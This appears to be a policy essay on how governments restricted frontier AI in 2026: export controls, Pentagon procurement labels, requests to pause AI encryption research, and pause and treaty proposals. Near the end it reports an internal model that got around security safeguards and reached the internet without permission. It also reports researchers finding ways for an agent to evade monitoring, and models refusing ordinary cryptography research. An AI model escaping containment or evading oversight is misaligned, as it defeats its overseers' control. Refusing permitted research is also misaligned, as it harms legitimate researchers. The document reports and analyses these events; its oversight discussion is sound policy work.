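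Officials can also argue that access to a model amounts to a slow release of the technology if a rival can copy much of the model by questioning it, which is known as distillation. Anthropic has complained of Chinese companies doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to extracting source code from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which it can run but people can barely read. With effort, an expert can work backwards from object code to something like the source. Yet under Section 734.13, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's replies a release.

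This argument is strong for foreigners inside the United States. It is weaker for users abroad, because the object-code exception applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code overseas is still an export. But a company that hosts a model doesn't send code overseas. BIS told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the government lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that already exists.

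Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, before the letter became public. Lawyers who had read the letter were more doubtful, and their view is more convincing. The order was probably lawful insofar as it kept foreign employees away from the weights, but it probably could not lawfully ban ordinary foreign customers.

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion argued that no statute authorized the order. It also invoked the *major questions doctrine*, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. A week later the controls had ended, and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export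 Controls in Law360*. Courts sometimes hear disputes over short-lived orders that could recur, but because Legion withdrew, no judge considered whether to do so here.

According to S&P Global, Kessler made clear at the July hearing that BIS could again restrict the models of a developer that stays outside the voluntary process, and that the industry understands this.

### The Pentagon's label and other emergency powers

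The June order was the government's second attempt that year to restrict Anthropic on security grounds. The first grew out of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designations followed in early March under two procurement laws, so the litigation went to two courts, which reached opposite results.

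The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems if an adversary might use that supplier for sabotage. The secretary must also find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The government gave its reasons for designating Anthropic in a four-page memorandum, and nothing in the record described which milder measures it had considered. In its August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal court in San Francisco found that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it. The court ruled that the designation violated the statute, that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand.

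The challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the label while the case continued, weighing what it called "relatively contained" harm to Anthropic against the military's needs during an active conflict (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic was considering a further challenge, and Axios expected the government to appeal against the August ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

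Both laws concern what the government and its contractors buy. They can cost a developer a great deal of business, but they can't take a model away from the public or stop its training.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act reaches further, allowing controls on many dealings in which foreigners have an interest once a president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat. Sanctions on Russia under the act already cover some cloud services. Its main limit for AI is the Berman Amendment, which forbids controls on "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a model's replies. In February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under the act, so officials can no longer count on courts to read it broadly.

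The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to prioritise government orders needed for national defence. Three days before announcing the supply chain label, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the act to make it provide Claude without its restrictions. As the San Francisco court observed, using it that way would have meant the company was essential to national security, not a threat to it. The act's main powers are for increasing production, so it is a poor basis for a freeze. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on large training runs, and such reports could help officials decide whom to restrict under another law.

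### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company would need permission to install such a model in a Malaysian data centre, but not to let Malaysian customers use it on servers in China. The June letter to Anthropic required a licence for both kinds of transaction.

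The Chinese distinction is much easier to apply, because a company always knows where it has installed a model but often doesn't know who is using it. But the distinction does nothing to stop a foreign attacker from jailbreaking the model or a rival from distilling it from its replies. It therefore suits a government that mainly wants to keep control of its technology, though the commerce ministry also lists preventing misuse among its aims.

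The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simplified licences for later open-source exports. Companies can read the list before it becomes final, which Anthropic could not do in June. But until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). The system's strictness will depend on how officials use the licences.

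### A procedure for the next emergency

Ninety minutes was too little time for Anthropic to repair its filters or work out which users it could keep serving. Officials can have good reason to withhold the details of a jailbreak from the public for a while, but not from the developer, who has to fix it. If officials did ask for a pause beforehand, a written request with the evidence attached would have taken little effort and would now show who refused what.

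Officials also had narrower options. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, so they could have told Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to that model until the filters were repaired. They could have let vetted American partners keep using Mythos 5, which they allowed two weeks later. For a general rule, Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a temporary classification that BIS can give to new technologies. BIS would have to publish the technical features that trigger the control, and the same control would apply to all developers.

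Anthropic had little prospect of a quick appeal. The letter gave no criteria for lifting the order, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary law under which courts review agencies' reasoning. A company can still argue that an order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution, but it cannot challenge the order simply because the evidence was poor.

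Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, proposes a permanent agency built around CAISI. It would have 30 days to review every frontier model before release. For an urgent threat it could spend 72 hours checking the claim, issue a temporary order, and then have 30 days to publish a written decision that a court could review. The burden of proof would lie with the government, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The remedies would rise with the danger:

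- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would have to repair and monitor the model.
- If the model gave moderate help to attackers, the agency could limit access and require more logging.
- If users could bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous ability, it could impose temporary restrictions.
- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

In June, the 72-hour check would have ended on the afternoon of Monday 15 June, about when Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials. The agency would then have ordered a repair if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak was right, or restricted the model if Sacks's was. The graded remedies therefore help only if the agency can establish the facts quickly. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough to check one specific claim about a model the agency has already tested, which seems reasonable for a jailbreak like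 Amazon's. But he puts the temporary order after the check, so a much worse jailbreak could circulate for three days. Congress could address this by letting the agency block only the affected function while it investigates.

The agency would also need far more people. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that an adequately equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year.

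Critics object that the companies would soon capture such an agency, since they have the expertise, the money and the most to gain from lenient reviews. Rasser replies that the June shutdown was already a case of capture, because it followed from a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary and no independent body had examined it. This overstates what is known, because the competitor, Amazon, also owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had little to gain from the shutdown, and Kessler denies that a phone call decided the matter. Rasser is right, though, that a system is easy to abuse when chief executives can telephone cabinet secretaries.

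Rasser goes too far in claiming that an agency would carry strictly less risk of capture than the present system. A private appeal to a minister affects one decision, whereas a captured agency could favour the same companies in every review for years. The proposal includes safeguards, such as staggered terms for the agency's leaders, a waiting period before they can join the industry, public funding instead of company fees, and an expiry date that would force Congress to reconsider the law. But fixed terms protect officials only as far as the courts let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss them.

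The plan for several competing private evaluators is riskier. If developers could choose among them, the evaluators would have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks shopped for good ratings on mortgage securities. The agency should assign the evaluator itself. Rasser would also require the agency to publish unclassified findings, which would let rivals and reporters compare how it treated similar jailbreaks at different companies.

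## Secrecy and requests to stop a line of research

An export control can take a finished model offline, but officials sometimes want to stop a discovery before anyone makes it. The US government reportedly tried this in 2026 by asking AI companies to pause research on breaking encryption. Governments and scientists have made similar attempts with nuclear weapons, cryptography and biology, with mixed results.

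### The encryption findings

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For instance, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product if they are large enough. RSA, a widely used system, depends on that problem, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different one. A large quantum computer could solve both, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, has been publishing "post-quantum" replacements since 2024. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that many organizations expected to have until about 2030 to switch.

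AI companies were at first open about their work in this field. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research.

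On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move to post-quantum encryption immediately, starting with an inventory of the encryption they use. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other cybersecurity offices disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed, in a statement published by Anthropic (2026), that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

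The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and nobody has officially named the algorithms. The NSA's guidance tells operators to remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the agency did not say anyone had broken those methods, and that none of them is currently approved for the government's most sensitive systems. Outsiders have had to guess, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of their guesses, including one by the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda. He infers from the guidance that the discovery may be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories.

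The pause itself is also uncertain. VandeHei attributes the request to the administration and does not know whether every company complied. According to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay by a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December that the NSA had asked the companies to pause and to leave further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. Barrett describes how the NSA pushed back against such reports on 8 December. Nobody has published a written request, so its date, scope and length are unknown.

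The evidence of compliance is weak. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. OpenAI could have had its own reasons for this, though it looks like compliance. Anthropic, however, published another attack on 30 November, a theoretical one on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical, and Anthropic may have done the work before any request. In their joint statement, both companies defend testing their models' ability to attack encryption and do not mention a pause.

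### Whether a pause would protect anyone

Stopping this research could make encryption less safe, because researchers who find a weakness before attackers do can warn everyone else. Suppose attackers will find a weakness in three years whatever American companies do, and replacing the affected encryption takes two and a half years after a warning. If a company finds the weakness and warns people today, the replacement will be finished six months before the attackers find it, but if a pause delays the company's discovery by a year, the replacement will be finished six months after.

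In a second case, the company has already found enough to justify a warning, and officials ask it to stop there. People still finish replacing the vulnerable systems in time, and a thief has less to steal. The 2026 request seems closer to this case, which makes it more defensible than a ban on looking for weaknesses. However, by stopping early, the company might miss evidence of which systems are in most danger, or a flaw in their replacements.

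The second case also depends on officials passing on the warning. VandeHei writes that the private talks had been going on since the summer, but the public warning came in December. Without the dates of the discoveries, outsiders can't tell how much time they lost. Neither a pause nor new encryption can protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, but their owners could at least change passwords and warn people whose secrets may come out.

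The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws that its agencies find, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and doubts that it covers mathematical attacks. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to have a say in these decisions. This would be a sensible condition for any future pause, since an agency that could exploit a weakness should not be the only judge of how long to hide it.

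### Information that is secret from birth

The US government can normally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced on its behalf. This means it normally can't classify a discovery that a private company makes with its own money. That might change if the work moved to small teams cooperating with the NSA, depending on the terms of the cooperation.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called *restricted data*, which covers how to design nuclear weapons, produce their explosive material and use that material to generate power. Congress loosened the law in 1954 to allow a private nuclear industry, and officials can declassify particular facts. Everything else in the category is what lawyers call "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person doesn't work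 for the government. Read literally, the act would cover a bomb design produced by an AI model, but no similar law covers methods of breaking encryption.

The government tested this power in 1979, when a political magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and factory tours. In March a federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication. He accepted that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the magazine's right to free speech, but feared that wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

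The ban lasted six months. During that time, a researcher working for the defence found secret reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information by Charles Hansen, a programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the born-secret rule is compatible with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

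It is hard to know how much nuclear secrecy achieved. Britain, the Soviet Union, China and France had all built hydrogen bombs by 1968. Nobody has shown that Morland's article helped anyone else build one. The main obstacle for a would-be nuclear state is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, conspicuous plants. A method for breaking encryption might also need a lot of computing power, but a state that already has a data centre could start at once.

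### Patents, papers and code

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to the defence agencies. If an agency thinks publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but the office can renew it as often as the agency asks. The inventor can't get a patent while the order is in force, but can ask for compensation. An inventor who tells anyone about the invention risks up to two years in prison. A little over 6,000 orders were in force at the end of the 2022 financial year, according to government figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists.

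Patent secrecy orders have worked badly on academic cryptography. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device. He protested publicly, and the government withdrew it within two months. In 1987 the Army obtained an order covering work that three Israeli scientists had already presented at conferences, and the government soon withdrew that one too. An AI company could avoid such an order by not applying for a patent, and it would seldom want one for an attack on encryption, since mathematics by itself can't be patented.

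The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, warned in 1979 that open academic research on cryptography could damage national security, and sought a way to control it. A group of academics convened by the American Council on Education rejected compulsory censorship. In 1981 it proposed that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented and argued against any restraint.

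Many cryptographers sent papers to the agency during the early 1980s, and nearly all of them were published. The scheme faded as the field grew and more of its members worked abroad or in companies. The scheme did little to slow open cryptography, which later made online shopping and banking possible. It may have kept a few details out of print, but nobody outside the agency can check whether that did any good.

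The next dispute, over software, began in the early 1990s, when the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. Bernstein sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful *prior restraint*, meaning a ban imposed before publication. An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in 1999, but withdrew its ruling to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its rules, the rehearing never took place, and the case ended in 2003.

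*Bernstein v. United States* is famous but does not bind other courts. In 2000, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, though that does not make every restriction on code illegal. American courts would probably treat a ban on publishing a paper about an AI discovery, or the code that implements it, as a prior restraint, and the government would have to meet a very high standard to defend it. A limit on running a model to search for attacks is easier to defend because it restricts an activity rather than a publication. A company could reply that it must run experiments before it can speak about their results, but courts have given that argument much less support.

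Requests raise a separate problem because a company that agrees to one has nothing to appeal. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. The difference depends partly on what power the official has and whether the company perceives a threat. The NSA examines AI companies' unreleased models, and the companies know that the government took two of Anthropic's models offline in June. If a company stayed silent about a discovery because officials hinted at similar treatment, it would have a reasonable case under *Vullo*, but it would still have to prove the hint. Officials who want to ask lawfully should put the request in writing and state that there is no penalty for refusing.

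### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They advised caution about using other animal DNA, but did not ask for limits on the rest of the field.

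The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, riskier ones needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few were still off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as experience showed that most of the work was safe.

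No public breach of the moratorium is known, and it did not cripple the field. Insulin made with the technique was on sale in the United States by 1983. But the absence of accidents doesn't prove that the precautions prevented any, since the risks may have been small all along. Compliance also became less certain once there was money to make. In 1977 scientists in San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results, and the public learned of it only when *Science* reported it.

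The organizers of Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the conference, but from the mid-1970s their government built up a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering. A moratorium among scientists worried about accidents does not protect against a state that wants the dangerous result.

### Bird flu papers and gain-of-function research

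Biologists disagreed much more in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In December an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The next month, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make the virus spread more easily between mammals. They exempted work on how well natural strains spread.

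The pause lasted just over a year, but the attempt to censor the papers failed within months. Nobody had a workable way to share the details only with the public health scientists who needed them. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers came out by June. The Dutch government had also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*, which it granted.

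In 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the White House stopped new grants for *gain-of-function* research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause covered 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted 10 of them, some of which concerned animal models and other tools for dealing with MERS. It ended after 38 months, in December 2017, when the government began reviewing such proposals one by one. There is no good measure of whether it made anyone safer. The pause did not cover privately funded work, and other countries could carry on.

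President Trump signed a broader order in May 2025 that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life science grants for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to write the policy and missed the deadline. Because the suspension depended on the government finishing the policy, scientists could not end it sooner by making their experiments safer.

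### What carries over to AI

The table compares the cases on four points that affect whether a restriction on research can work.

| Case | Groups able to do the work | Who paid | Could outsiders see a breach? | Did scientists agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | Few could build a bomb, many could explain it | States, for the weapons | Yes, once in print | Divided |
| Cryptography papers, 1981 | Dozens, then hundreds | Partly the state | Yes, once in print | To voluntary review, with dissent |
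| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A few dozen, growing quickly | Mostly the state | Seldom before publication | Mostly yes |
| Bird flu, 2012 | A few | Mostly the state | Seldom before publication | To a short pause, but not to censorship |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | A few dozen | The state | Through grant reports | Divided |
| Breaking encryption with AI, 2026 | Three known companies at the front | The companies | No, unless someone publishes or talks | Mostly no |

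The best argument that a pause could work for AI is that so few groups are involved. Officials could reach all three companies with a few telephone calls, whereas Berg had to appeal to scientists around the world. But this advantage may not last, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the leaders, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves point out that there are laboratories outside the United States. Finding such attacks may also depend more on having a good enough model than on a company's secret methods, in which case every developer that catches up could find them too.

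The NIH could enforce its rules by threatening to withdraw grants, but the government cannot use that threat against AI companies, which pay for this research themselves. It does buy their products and can threaten export controls, but these are much blunter tools. A university that lost a grant for one virus project could continue its other research, while an order like the one in June takes away a company's product for reasons unrelated to how the company conducted its research.

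A breach would be harder to see than in most of the earlier cases. Bird flu research needs special laboratories, animals and trained staff, while an attack on encryption might need only a few people and some time on a company's servers. A state that found an attack would have a strong reason to keep it secret and use it to read other people's messages. Unlike research with pencil and paper, the work of AI agents leaves logs. An inspector inside the company could search those for work on encryption, but not in a country that refuses inspectors.

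Agreement among scientists mattered most at Asilomar, where scientists proposed the moratorium on their own work. There is little such agreement now. Blaze (2026), a cryptographer, wrote on 30 November that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers", because the field improves through inconvenient discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes a similar case for testing systems by attacking them, and Anthropic and OpenAI cite its argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), written for a technology think tank, argues that restrictions could leave Americans more exposed. All three are speaking publicly, and Soghoian understands that those who have seen the findings are sworn to secrecy. If the details would change the experts'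 minds, secrecy is preventing the agreement that a pause needs.

Cryptographers do generally accept a narrower restraint, keeping a new attack secret for a while so that others can repair their systems. Like the Asilomar precautions, this controls how people handle dangerous results without stopping the research. Under a similar rule, AI companies could keep testing encryption on isolated machines if they reported their findings and agreed on a date for making them public.

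Grubbs reports that AI models are now refusing to help his academic colleagues with ordinary cryptographic research that they would have helped with a few weeks earlier, and that Anthropic announced sweeping new limits on customers while he was writing. He fears that this could give the NSA the control over independent cryptography that it failed to get in earlier decades. Companies may yet loosen their filters, but the refusals already affect some of the people best able to check the new encryption standards. Companies could give these researchers the special access they already give vetted cybersecurity specialists, if the companies, and not the NSA, decided who qualified.

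## Pauses and treaties, and how compliance could be checked

Officials reportedly asked three companies, all reachable by telephone, to pause encryption research. A freeze on frontier training would have to bind every developer that could take the leader's place, including some in countries that distrust each other. Each developer could gain by continuing while the others stopped.

### Why a freeze may not last

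If a company three months ahead of its nearest rival stops training for six months while the rival carries on, the rival catches up halfway through and ends up three months ahead. The freeze holds back the frontier for three months, and the company loses its lead and probably some customers and staff. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did.

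An agreement can deter cheating if the parties punish it. Suppose a country gains 3 units by cheating and loses 10 if it is caught, perhaps through sanctions. If the chance of detection is *p*, its average gain from cheating is 3 − 10*p*, so it does better by complying only when the chance of detection exceeds 30%. If the gain from cheating is 9, the chance has to exceed 90%, and if the gain is more than 10, even certain detection is not enough. A treaty is therefore hardest to enforce among governments that expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage.

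Whether the government complies also depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. If it believes that cheating carries a 10% chance of a disaster with a loss of 40, the expected gain of 3 from cheating becomes an expected loss of 1. It would then comply without inspectors.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random from a range of width μ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance that the winner avoids disaster equals its safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

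If no team knows its own or anyone else's ability, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), that level is 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. If the two teams have an enmity of 0.5, both choose full safety and the risk disappears, because neither minds losing enough to risk a disaster.

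Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous, because teams that know the race is close cut more corners. If all teams can see each other's ability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. With two teams and the same numbers as before, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

The model omits treaties and punishments, and it assumes that a single winner takes everything. Even so, it implies that inspectors should report whether a country is keeping to the limits, but not how its AI systems compare with a rival's. It also suggests that a promise to share the benefits of AI could reduce the danger by making defeat less damaging.

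### Two open letters

In a letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause for six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer stopped. By the end of the year OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, Google had launched Gemini and xAI had its own model. Governments responded with milder measures. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England, but it set no limits on development.

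In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research. But Amodei also wants time for public debate, and governments could have used a pause in 2023 to hold that debate or to develop the inspection methods they still lack.

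On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the second letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that they asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. The programmer and blogger Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324.

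OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. According to Axios, the signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone. The letter did not commit the companies to anything, but it addressed a weakness of the 2023 letter, which had called for a pause without any means of checking compliance.

### Amodei's three steps

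Amodei went further on 12 September, asking the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that he had concluded from the Hugging Face attack that a more capable swarm of agents, behaving just as badly, might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted training to continue, but with enough time for developers to make each model safe and for outsiders to confirm it. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

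The first step is to place outside evaluators inside each company with access like that of employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators station in some banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. It is the most useful of the three because a promise to slow down means little unless somebody can check whether the company keeps it.

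In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

The third step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the levels of agreement Amodei has in mind. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

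The comparison with nuclear arms control is weak in two ways. Satellite images could show how many missile silos a country had, but they cannot show how fast its AI is improving. And if AI progress compounds, a small violation would shift the balance much more than a few extra missiles would have. If two countries start level and one secretly improves its AI by 10% a month while the other keeps to an agreed 5%, the first country's AI will be about 1.75 times as advanced after a year.

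Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He added that companies need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Musk, the head of xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, which gave Musk a commercial reason to be friendly. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that leaders at Google also supported a coordinated slowdown. Others accused Amodei of seeking a market advantage.

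President Trump rejected the idea within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*), and he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces". He accepted that some regulation was necessary but did not say what kind (PBS News, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

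Later that day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". The accord adopts something close to Amodei's first step, and its signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had played down the danger. But it is voluntary and does not limit the pace of development.

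Amodei still opposes a full freeze. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He relies instead on a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts careful practices and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. This works best for a leading company, and he admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals then copy the race to superintelligence as well as the safety practices, which is not worth it if those practices are inadequate.

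### What companies have stopped so far

OpenAI has gone furthest in halting work. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the cause was an internal model that had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

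OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, which directly addresses the cause of the September halt. The company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also requires a safety case, and a review both before a model moves from research to staff use and before it is released.

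These are substantial changes for an 11-day halt, but no regulator had to approve the restart, and the halt was too short to show whether a company would accept losing its lead. Outside tests also gave good reason to be sceptical of OpenAI's monitoring. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported on three weeks of tests by one of its own researchers and one from Redwood Research. The two researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

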